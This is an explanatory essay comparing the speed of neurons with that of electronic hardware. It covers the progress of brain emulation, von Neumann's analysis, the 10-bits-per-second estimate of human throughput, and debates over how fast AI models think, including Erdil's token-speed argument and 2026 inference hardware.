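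$$\tau\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I(t).$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage it returns to without input, $I(t)$ is the input from other neurons (scaled to be a voltage), and $\tau$ is the time constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage resets.

Suppose the voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, there is no input, and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. After one millisecond, the exact solution is 9.512 millivolts above rest. A computer that takes a single step of one millisecond gets 9.500, an error of 0.012. If it takes ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead, it gets 9.511, an error of about 0.001. Smaller steps would reduce the error further.

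The computer's answer is never exact, but noise in the neuron limits how much accuracy can matter. If random molecular motion makes the voltage jitter by 0.1 millivolts, both of the computer's errors are much smaller than the jitter. If the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts, it has only about 1,000 distinguishable levels, and a computer can store any one of them in ten binary digits. No other part of the brain could reliably use finer differences, because the noise would swamp them.

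Small differences can still add up, as Godfrey-Smith warned about silicon neurons, so an emulation could not predict exactly what a particular person will say on a given day. It only has to act in a way that the person might have.

Turing illustrated this with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. Its answers varied slightly, so a digital computer could not predict exactly what it would give for π. But the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

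So the fact that brains are continuous is not a serious obstacle. Noise limits how precisely a computer has to track each quantity, but not how many quantities it has to track. If thinking depended on the position of every molecule in the brain, a computer would have far too many positions to track, even at ten digits each.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Another objection is that a computer could perfectly simulate a brain, but the simulation would not think. Searle compared such a simulation to one of a storm, which does not make anyone wet.

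The usual reply is that simulating some processes also carries them out. If a phone runs a program that simulates a pocket calculator, and someone types in 12 × 12, the phone really multiplies, because the simulation leaves out nothing that multiplication involves. Similarly, anyone who loses to a simulated chess player has lost a game of chess.

Whether a computer can reproduce intelligence depends on whether intelligence is a physical effect, like rain, or something that can be passed on as information, like the answer to a sum.

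Intelligence is mostly like calculation. A doctor who makes a diagnosis over the telephone has made a diagnosis, and so has an emulated doctor who gives the same advice for the same reasons. Some goals do need physical effects, and an emulated surgeon who operates on a simulated patient doesn't cure a real one. But a human surgeon's brain acts by sending signals to muscles, and an engineer could send an emulation's signals to a robot's arms.

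Whether the emulated doctor would feel anything is a separate question.

### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain, but they have made much progress with smaller brains. The table shows roughly how far they had got by 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | A wiring map since 1986, and models with simulated bodies that reproduce specific behaviours |
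| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Several complete adult wiring maps, and a model of almost the whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A detailed map of one small piece of cortex |
| Human | About 100 billion | Very large simulations with simplified neurons, but no map of a whole brain |

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard than Chalmers does. It calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

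Even a single neuron is complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial neural network to copy a detailed computer model of one large cell from the cortex. The network needed between five and eight layers of artificial neurons to predict well, to the millisecond, when the cell would fire in response to the same inputs. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Their network copied a model of a neuron, not a living one, but the result suggests that a computer can learn what a neuron does and that chemical details matter.

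The whole-brain fruit-fly model of 2024 uses much simpler neurons. Philip Shiu and his colleagues built it from a wiring map that other researchers had made by photographing very thin slices of a fly's brain with electron microscopes. The model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every neuron follows a leaky integrate-and-fire equation. An AI system inferred which chemical each connection uses, and that chemical determines whether the connection excites or inhibits the next neuron.

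The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes their finding that the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which a fly needs to start feeding. This is impressive for a model with such crude neurons, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a lot about simple circuits. The result is weaker evidence about memory or learning, which depend on connections that change.

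In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had connected this model to a simulated fly's body. The virtual fly walked, groomed itself and drank. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converted events such as touching food into signals to sensory neurons, then used the activity of a few output neurons to control the body. One pair of neuron types controlled turning, and another type controlled forward speed. The brain model therefore determined when the fly turned or sped up, but other software calculated how to move the legs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the new link between brain and body, so outsiders could not check it.

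Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works like a real brain. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body. The worm's network received sensory information from the fly's body, and an artificial neural network, trained by trial and error, turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" because the trained network could make up for the wrong brain.

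The same caution applies to the clips people posted of a fruit fly's "brain" playing video games, after the recent release of a wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system. One of the games was Beat Saber, in which players slice blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and concluded that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained on a single track, made little use of its visual input, and could not play other tracks.

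Mammals are much harder. In April 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. Zanichelli and colleagues say such combined data are exceptionally rare.

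The estimated cost of mapping a brain is falling fast. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a map of a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. The essay now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to better ways of enlarging and colouring tissue and to AI that traces neurons. That is less than $1.50 per neuron, and at the same price a map of a human brain would cost about $140 billion. The essay forecasts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, but that depends on much more than cheaper maps.

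### What wiring maps leave out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect to which. The electron microscope images used to make it reveal little about the receptors at each synapse or the ion channels (tiny gates in the membrane) that determine how easily a neuron fires. Two synapses might look alike but have quite different effects. Maps also do not directly measure neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, for instance when an animal is hungry. A single map cannot show how connections strengthen or weaken as the animal learns, because it is made from slices of a dead brain.

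Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until it matched. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded individual impulses from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They also say nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include glial cells, which surround and support neurons, and gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically without a chemical signal.

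Bigger computers will not solve this problem. Researchers have already used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. A network with the right number of neurons but without a real brain's connections and chemistry does not emulate anyone's brain. These gaps count against emulating a human brain soon, but much less against the possibility of ever doing it, since every missing item is a physical quantity that someone might learn to measure.

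### Intelligence without copying a brain

Premise 3 doesn't require emulating a brain. Chalmers also considers writing an AI program directly, training one by machine learning, and evolving one by repeated variation and selection. He argues separately for the evolutionary route: natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it faster. But evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, and we can't rule that out from a single success.

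These other routes also weaken an objection from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that brains work by following explicit rules about symbols. He may well have been right about brains, but artificial neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, and nobody writes explicit rules for most of what they do.

A machine that works differently from a brain might also need less computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so estimates based on the brain can at most show an amount of computing power that would be enough, rather than the minimum needed. He adds that a computer with enough power would still need the right software, which might be very hard to create.

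## How fast are neurons and electronic circuits?

The speed argument starts from the fact that neurons signal far more slowly than electronic parts switch. Published estimates of the difference range from about 10,000 times in the 1950s to 20 million times in 2014, mostly because chips got faster, but partly because people compared different things.

### How a neuron signals

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Signals from other neurons open channels in its membrane that let ions (electrically charged atoms) through. If enough positive charge enters to raise the voltage to roughly −55 millivolts, the neuron fires. Sodium ions rush in and the voltage jumps above zero, then potassium ions flow out and bring it back down. This pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond.

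The spike travels along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. In a bare axon, each patch of membrane has to charge up and fire before it can set off the next patch. Many axons are insulated with myelin, a fatty layer with small gaps. In these axons the membrane fires only at the gaps, so the spike travels much faster.

At the end of the axon, the spike lets calcium into the cell, and small packets release a chemical into the synapse. The chemical's molecules drift across a gap of about 20 nanometres and attach to the next neuron, where they open channels and the process starts again.

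### How a transistor switches

A transistor in a computer chip is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on its control terminal draws electrons into a narrow channel of silicon, which lets current flow. Removing the voltage empties the channel and stops the current. The electrons travel only tens of nanometres, so the transistor switches in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Engineers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, such as one that outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

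A processor's clock runs much more slowly than its transistors can switch. During one tick, a signal may have to pass through a dozen or more logic gates and the wires between them, and the tick must be long enough for the slowest route. At 3 gigahertz (3 billion ticks per second), a tick lasts about 333 picoseconds, in which light travels 10 centimetres.

### The speeds compared

The highest firing rate in the table below comes from Nautilus, and the average rate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). The other figures are typical values from physiology and engineering, but individual cells and chips vary.

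| Measure | Neurons | Electronic circuits |
|---|---|---|
| One switching event | About 1 millisecond for a spike | Roughly 1 to 10 picoseconds for a logic gate |
| Recovery | 1 to 2 milliseconds when no new spike is possible, then several more when it takes a stronger input | Part of the switching time |
| Peak rate | Up to about 1,000 spikes per second, though 200 or less is more usual | 2 to 5 billion clock ticks per second |
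| Average rate | A few spikes per second in the cortex | Depends on the work the chip is doing |
| Signal speed | About 5 to 120 metres per second in insulated axons, 0.5 to 2 in bare ones | About 200 million metres per second in copper cable or optical fibre |
| Delay at a synapse | About 0.5 to 1 millisecond at the fastest synapses | No direct equivalent |
| Fetching stored data | No separate step, since the synapses themselves store the strengths of the connections | About 1 to 20 nanoseconds from cache (small memories on the chip), 60 to 100 from main memory |

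A spike that covers 15 centimetres of brain at 10 metres per second takes

$$\frac{0.15\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{m/s}} = 0.015\ \text{s} = 15\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

Light in 300 metres of optical fibre takes

$$\frac{300\ \text{m}}{2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s}} = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{s} = 1.5\ \text{microseconds}.$$

So a signal could cross a data centre 300 metres long in a ten-thousandth of the time a spike takes to cross a head. The fastest axons would narrow the gap somewhat, but they mostly connect the spinal cord with muscles and sense organs.

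For the rate of switching, people often compare a neuron that fires 200 times per second with a processor that runs at 2 gigahertz:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{Hz}}{200\ \text{Hz}} = 10^{7}.$$

Nautilus also gives 10 million, but it compares 10 billion arithmetic operations per second with 1,000 spikes. *Brain* (2014), a paper on how neurons might use noise for logic, gives 20 million. With a peak of 1,000 spikes per second and a 2-gigahertz clock, the ratio would be only 2 million. The factor of $10^7$ is therefore a reasonable round number, but its first digit is not reliable.

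Waiting for memory reduces the speed advantage of electronic circuits. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through about 300 clock cycles while it waits 100 nanoseconds for data from main memory. But that wait is only a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, so the slowest electronic entry in the table is still thousands of times faster than a synapse.

### Average firing rates

Most neurons in the cortex fire far below their peak rate most of the time. If we use 2 spikes per second instead of 200, the ratio of $10^7$ becomes $10^9$, although neither the neuron nor the chip has changed. A neuron's peak rate matters for latency because it limits how soon the neuron can respond again. The average rate matters for throughput and energy, but a low average doesn't mean the neuron is slow, since it reflects how often the neuron has something to signal.

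A comparison that uses the average firing rate of neurons should also use the average switching rate of transistors, because most transistors in a processor do not switch on any given clock cycle.

A rare spike can also carry quite a lot of information, whereas a clock tick carries none because it always comes when expected. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes–no question with two equally likely answers. If a neuron fires once in a given second, and the next neuron responds differently depending on the millisecond in which the spike arrives, the spike picks out one of 1,000 moments. That gives about 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives a similar upper limit for neurons that fire a few times per second. Measurements in many species are lower, at about 2 bits per spike, according to Zheng and Meister.

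### Why neurons are slow

Axons carry signals more slowly than copper cables partly because their membranes have to keep rebuilding the voltage. In a cable, the signal is a change in the electric field, which moves at a large fraction of the speed of light even though the electrons barely move. An axon is a poor conductor and its membrane leaks, so a voltage fades within a few millimetres unless the membrane rebuilds it. Rebuilding takes time because proteins have to change shape to open the channels, and enough ions have to flow through them to recharge the membrane.

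Thicker axons conduct faster, but they take up a lot of room. The speed of an axon without myelin rises roughly with the square root of its diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume. The axon that squid use to escape predators is up to a millimetre thick, yet it conducts at only about 25 metres per second. Myelin increases speed while taking up much less space, and without it a human brain of the same size would be slower.

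Energy limits how often neurons can fire. After a spike, molecular pumps use energy to push sodium back out of the cell and bring potassium back in. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts and gives a more recent count of 86 billion neurons, which works out to less than a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex could sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron, or one every six seconds.

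*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation does. It also reports that the volume and energy use of axons rise with the square of the rate at which they transmit information. Doubling that rate therefore quadruples both, so a brain does best to send only the information it needs, as slowly as it can.

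Energy use also limits the speed of chips. Clock speeds rose quickly until about 2005 and have risen slowly since, mainly because faster switching produced more heat than engineers could remove. Newer chips get most of their extra computing power from doing more operations at once.

### Von Neumann's comparison

In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and early transistors of his day. He noted that a neuron can pass on a pulse within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but then takes about 15 milliseconds to recover completely. He thought the longer time was the fairer measure, because a computing part has to be ready for its next job. Tubes and transistors took between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ seconds, including recovery, so he estimated that they were $10^4$ to $10^5$ times faster than neurons.

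Neurons were far smaller than artificial parts and used far less energy. Von Neumann assumed that a brain had 10 billion neurons and ran on 10 watts, which is a billionth of a watt per neuron. A transistor used about a tenth of a watt and a vacuum tube 5 to 10 watts. He put the brain's energy advantage at a factor of $10^8$ or $10^9$, and its advantage in volume at about the same. Dividing this factor by the speed advantage of artificial parts, he concluded that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as artificial parts of the same total volume or power.

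He inferred that an efficient brain would have many slow parts and do as much as possible at once, while an efficient computer would have fewer, faster parts and do more of its work one step at a time. But he warned that the two arrangements are not fully interchangeable, because some operations need the results of others.

Von Neumann also argued that the brain's calculations have little "logical depth", his term for serial depth. Small errors early in a long calculation grow as later steps build on them, so the computers of the 1950s worked to ten or twelve decimal places. Nerves that signal a quantity by firing between 50 and 200 times per second are precise to only two or three. If errors grew in a brain as they do in a computer, a long chain of steps would give a meaningless result, so he expected the brain's chains to be short. His example was the retina, which reorganises the whole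 visual image in three successive synapses.

This argument is suggestive, but precision can improve during a computation. Nautilus points out that a neuron can average the signals from 100 others that carry the same information. If each signal is accurate to 1 part in 100 and their errors are independent, the average is accurate to about 1 part in 1,000. People also carry out the many steps of long division by writing down exact digits as they go. Von Neumann allowed for cases like long division by suggesting that mathematics may be a secondary language, built on a different one that the brain uses.

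Von Neumann's contrast between parallel brains and serial computers has held up less well. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, carries out thousands of operations at once, so a computer with fast parts no longer has to work through operations one at a time. The chip has 80 billion transistors, nearly as many as a brain has neurons, and draws up to 700 watts. Each transistor uses about 40 times as much power as a neuron, whereas von Neumann's factor was at least 100 million. This comparison favors the chip, because a neuron does much more than a transistor. Von Neumann suggested that it might be better to count synapses, and with 100 trillion of those, the brain's advantage in power per part rises to a factor of about 40,000.

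### The 100-step limit

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to limit how many steps a quick thought can have. A person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second. If a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and affect the next neuron, the number of steps in a row is at most

$$d = \frac{T}{\ell} = \frac{0.5\ \text{s}}{0.005\ \text{s}} = 100.$$

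Computer programs of the time needed millions of serial steps to do far less with a picture. The brain cannot run such a program one instruction at a time in that half second, so it has to do a great deal in parallel, as von Neumann had thought.

Some recognition is faster still. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether they contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp detected a difference in brain activity between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, which is enough time for about 30 steps.

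The 5 milliseconds is a round figure. If a step took 2 milliseconds, half a second would allow 250 steps, and if it took 20, only 25. A step can also be complex. The artificial network that copied a detailed model of a single cortical neuron needed five to eight layers, so 100 neural steps might correspond to 500 to 800 layers of simple artificial neurons. This would still be shallow compared with an ordinary computer program, but not with many neural networks.

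The limit applies only to quick tasks. A mathematician who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. The limit also does not restrict the total amount of work, since billions of neurons can take part in every step.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, measured the speed of people instead of neurons. They asked how many different things someone could do in the next second, and converted the answer to bits. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of information on average, so the typist's rate is

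$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{letter}} = 10\ \text{bits/s}.$$

Meister explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Slow fingers are not the main reason the number is so low. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, which is 65 bits, and one record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. The estimates for other activities are mostly of the same order:

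| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits per second that a whole person transmits. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards all but about one part in 100 million. A single cortical neuron that fires a few times per second transmits about as much as the whole person.

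"About 10 bits per second" loosely describes estimates that range from 5 to 50, and some of the variation comes from how the rates are calculated. The estimate is 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speaking, even though people listen about as fast as others speak. The difference is probably mainly because the two calculations make different allowances for how predictable speech is.

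Most of the published objections concern what the estimate omits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so striking a key slightly harder adds nothing because the text stays the same. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that this excludes most of what the nervous system does. In their view, as Xie and Alanwar report it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons and carries most of the information. For example, the constant small corrections that keep someone balanced while walking over rough ground and chatting don't count towards the 10 bits. Sauerbrei accepts the rest of the estimate, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes him as calling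 the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious learning, using the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex becomes tuned to a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. After weeks of looking, this narrowing amounts to $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. Their calculation shows that a dramatic change in the brain can involve very little information, but it covers only one simple feature of what the kittens saw and is little help in estimating how much else they learned without attending to it.

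The rate also leaves out the processing that precedes a choice. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits by choosing one, whether the choice takes a second or ten minutes. If the player thinks hard for the full ten minutes, the rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. So 10 bits per second describes how fast people can take in or express a choice, not how much processing goes into making it.

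The estimate adds a puzzle to von Neumann's picture of the brain as a parallel machine. The eye handles a million signals in parallel, but even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would shrink if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that it is "a deep mystery" why they can't. A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the reason, since one realistic model of a simple decision circuit uses just 2,000, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

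## Would faster switching make a machine think faster?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known picture of a machine that thinks as people do, only much faster. He calls it a speed superintelligence, and his simplest example is an emulated brain running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The world outside would seem almost to have stopped. If a friend dropped a teacup, a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A cup that falls one metre takes 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at that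 speed, so it would have to be a short nap.)

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises two other kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom describes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do at all. The notes suggest that one person working ten times faster would look up a fact online much sooner than ten people searching at once.

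Bostrom argues for fast machines partly on the grounds that their parts are ten million times faster than neurons. The speed argument relies on premise 3, that thought speeds up as much as the parts do, to turn a ratio like this into a claim about thinking.

### The 10,000-fold calculation

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious calculation. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for every spike of a neuron. If transistors switch a billion times per second and even fast neurons fire only 100 times per second, the machine's advantage is

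$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{switchings/s}}{1{,}000\ \text{switchings/spike} \times 100\ \text{spikes/s}} = 10^{4}.$$

So it would think 10,000 times faster than a person. (With neurons at their peak of 1,000 spikes per second, the answer would be 1,000.)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, that they mean 1,000 switchings in series, with any number of transistors working side by side. In their illustration, hundreds of transistors record the strength of a spike and have to change state 1,000 times in a row, because the spike meets 999 other influences along its route and each one alters the effect of the next. Some critics thought that 1,000 was absurdly low. It would be if it counted every transistor operation needed to imitate a neuron, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains thousands of transistors.

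They add that the figure covers only what a spike passes on, so it is not an estimate for a full simulation of a neuron down to its neurotransmitters. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switchings in series.

A rough calculation suggests that an electronic circuit could reproduce a neuron's activity tens of thousands of times faster than the cell itself. The artificial network that copied a detailed model of a cortical neuron had up to eight layers. Suppose each unit in a layer multiplies a few thousand pairs of numbers at once, then adds the products two by two, which takes 12 rounds. If a signal passes through about 30 logic gates for the multiplication and 10 for each round of addition, it passes through 150 gates per layer and 1,200 in eight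 layers. At 10 picoseconds per gate, the circuit would need 12 nanoseconds, plus delays in the wires, to work out one millisecond of the neuron's activity. But it would need millions of multipliers for every neuron, and nobody has built a brain-sized machine remotely like that.

### Erdil's objection

The chips that run today's AI share a limited number of multipliers among all of a model's connections, and they spend much of their time moving data around. In his 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil bases his objection to equating clock speed with thinking speed on this. His example is Nvidia's A100, which runs at 1.41 gigahertz. It needs about 30 clock ticks to reach its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to reach the next one. Including setup time, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to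 use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks.

His limit of 50 tokens per second follows from this. A typical large language model of the time had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in series, so it needed at least 20 milliseconds per token. The chip could serve many users in that time, but it couldn't start on a user's next token until it had finished that user's current one.

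Erdil went a little too far in concluding that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. By his own conversion, 50 tokens per second is around 20 words, while a person typing quickly manages perhaps one. The model is also ahead when we count steps in series. If half a second of brain activity is equivalent to 500 to 800 layers of artificial neurons, a full second is equivalent to 1,000 to 1,600. The model does 10,000 multiplications in series per second, so by this measure it is roughly six to ten times faster. But its parts are about ten million times faster than the brain's, so Erdil was right that the speed of the parts is a very poor guide to the speed of thought.

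### Token speeds in 2025 and 2026

Some services now run far above 50 tokens per second. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison relayed the chip company Cerebras's claim that it could run Qwen3-Coder at 2,000 tokens per second. That model has 480 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), though it uses only about 35 billion of them for each token. The testing firm Artificial Analysis later measured Cerebras at 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia reached a higher speed with a much smaller model.

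| Date | Model | Tokens per second | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Typical large model on ordinary AI chips | 50 | Erdil's estimate |
| 2025 | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 2,000 | Cerebras's claim |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, a trillion parameters | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |

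The last figure somewhat overstates the hardware's advantage, because the test sent that hardware one request at a time while the rival services were handling many customers at once. Nvidia also showed the same model running at 10,996 tokens per second, a speed measured only by its own staff.

Most customers still get close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second. OpenAI describes Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than its standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second for the standard service. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable.

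The fast services rely on unusual hardware. *Cerebras*, a newsletter article from February 2026, explains that memory is the main limit on how fast a chip can produce tokens one at a time, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every token. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it needs about 9 milliseconds to read a model with 31 billion one-byte parameters. That limits one chip to about 110 tokens per second for one user, however fast its transistors are.

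Cerebras gets around this by making each chip out of a whole silicon wafer, with room for a lot of fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's new rack spreads the parameters over the fast memory of 256 smaller chips. Together these can read 40,000 trillion bytes per second, so they could read the same 31 billion parameters in less than a microsecond. But each of these chips holds only about 500 million bytes, so a model of this size needs 62 of them and a trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000.

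Software can also make a model generate text faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* partly credits the Kimi result to speculative decoding, in which a quicker method predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, the model gets several tokens in one serial step.

The clock speeds of AI chips hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, while the best token speeds for large models rose at least fifteenfold. This supports Erdil's view that clock speed is the wrong thing to look at. It also shows that his figure of 50 tokens per second reflected how chips were used, not a limit of silicon.

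### Dedicated circuits and long distances

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that a machine built purely for speed would have a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, much as a brain has a separate synapse. An H100 has the equivalent of about 560,000 multipliers. Such a machine for a model with 175 billion connections would therefore need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, but the engineer estimated that it would run one or two million times faster than a brain.

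Erdil answered that distance would limit the clock speed. A machine with $10^{15}$ multipliers, enough for every synapse in a human brain on the higher estimates, would cover nearly two square kilometres at the H100's density. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so if a signal had to cross the machine on every clock tick, the clock could run at only about 300 kilohertz, which is 300 times the one kilohertz the engineer had assumed for the brain.

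The engineer pointed out that nobody would run the whole machine on one clock. Thousands of chips would each keep their own time, and each cluster would handle one layer and send its results to the next. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify the factor of a million. If the two square kilometres contained 200 layers, each layer would fill a square 100 metres across. A signal in optical fibre would take half a microsecond to cross it, which is one two-thousandth of a one-millisecond step in a brain. Delays in real hardware are similar. Tom's Hardware reports that a message takes 350 nanoseconds to get from one chip to another in Nvidia's new rack. So for a machine with as many parts as a brain, a speed-up in the thousands looks much more plausible than one in the millions, unless engineers can pack the parts far more tightly.

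Another commenter thought the brain's computation could run at vastly higher power and speed on silicon, because chips already tolerate so much heat. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick, while a brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The commenter's view was that evolution had to run the brain slowly to keep it cool and fed.

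The comparison is unfair to the brain because it leaves out everything around the chip. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and takes up about 150 litres, most of it fans, metal and air. That is about 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the brain's figure. Better cooling would raise this density, but by much less than a factor of 100,000.

### Serial depth or throughput?

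Erdil thinks people should compare minds by throughput, because a model's abilities depend heavily on how much arithmetic goes into training and running it. If all the world's AI systems did far more arithmetic per second than all the world's brains, he would accept that AI thought faster in an important sense. Others replied that to do decades of work in a year, each line of thought has to run faster, and more throughput alone doesn't achieve that. They added that neural networks should allow this, since their serial depth is low. Multiplying two large matrices takes a huge number of separate operations, but with enough hardware most of them can happen at once.

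Both sides have hold of a real limit. If a task needs $W$ operations in total and the machine does $R$ per second, then with serial depth $d$ and latency $\ell$ as before, the task takes at least

$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{W}{R},\ d\,\ell\right).$$

In Erdil's example, one token took up to $10^{12}$ operations and an H100 does about $10^{15}$ per second, so throughput alone would have allowed a token every millisecond. But each token also required 200 steps, one after another, of 100 microseconds each, so it took 20 milliseconds.

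Cerebras and Nvidia have since announced a system that handles the two limits separately. A language model can process all the words of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. In the design Cerebras describes, Nvidia's chips process the prompt and Cerebras's produce the answer.

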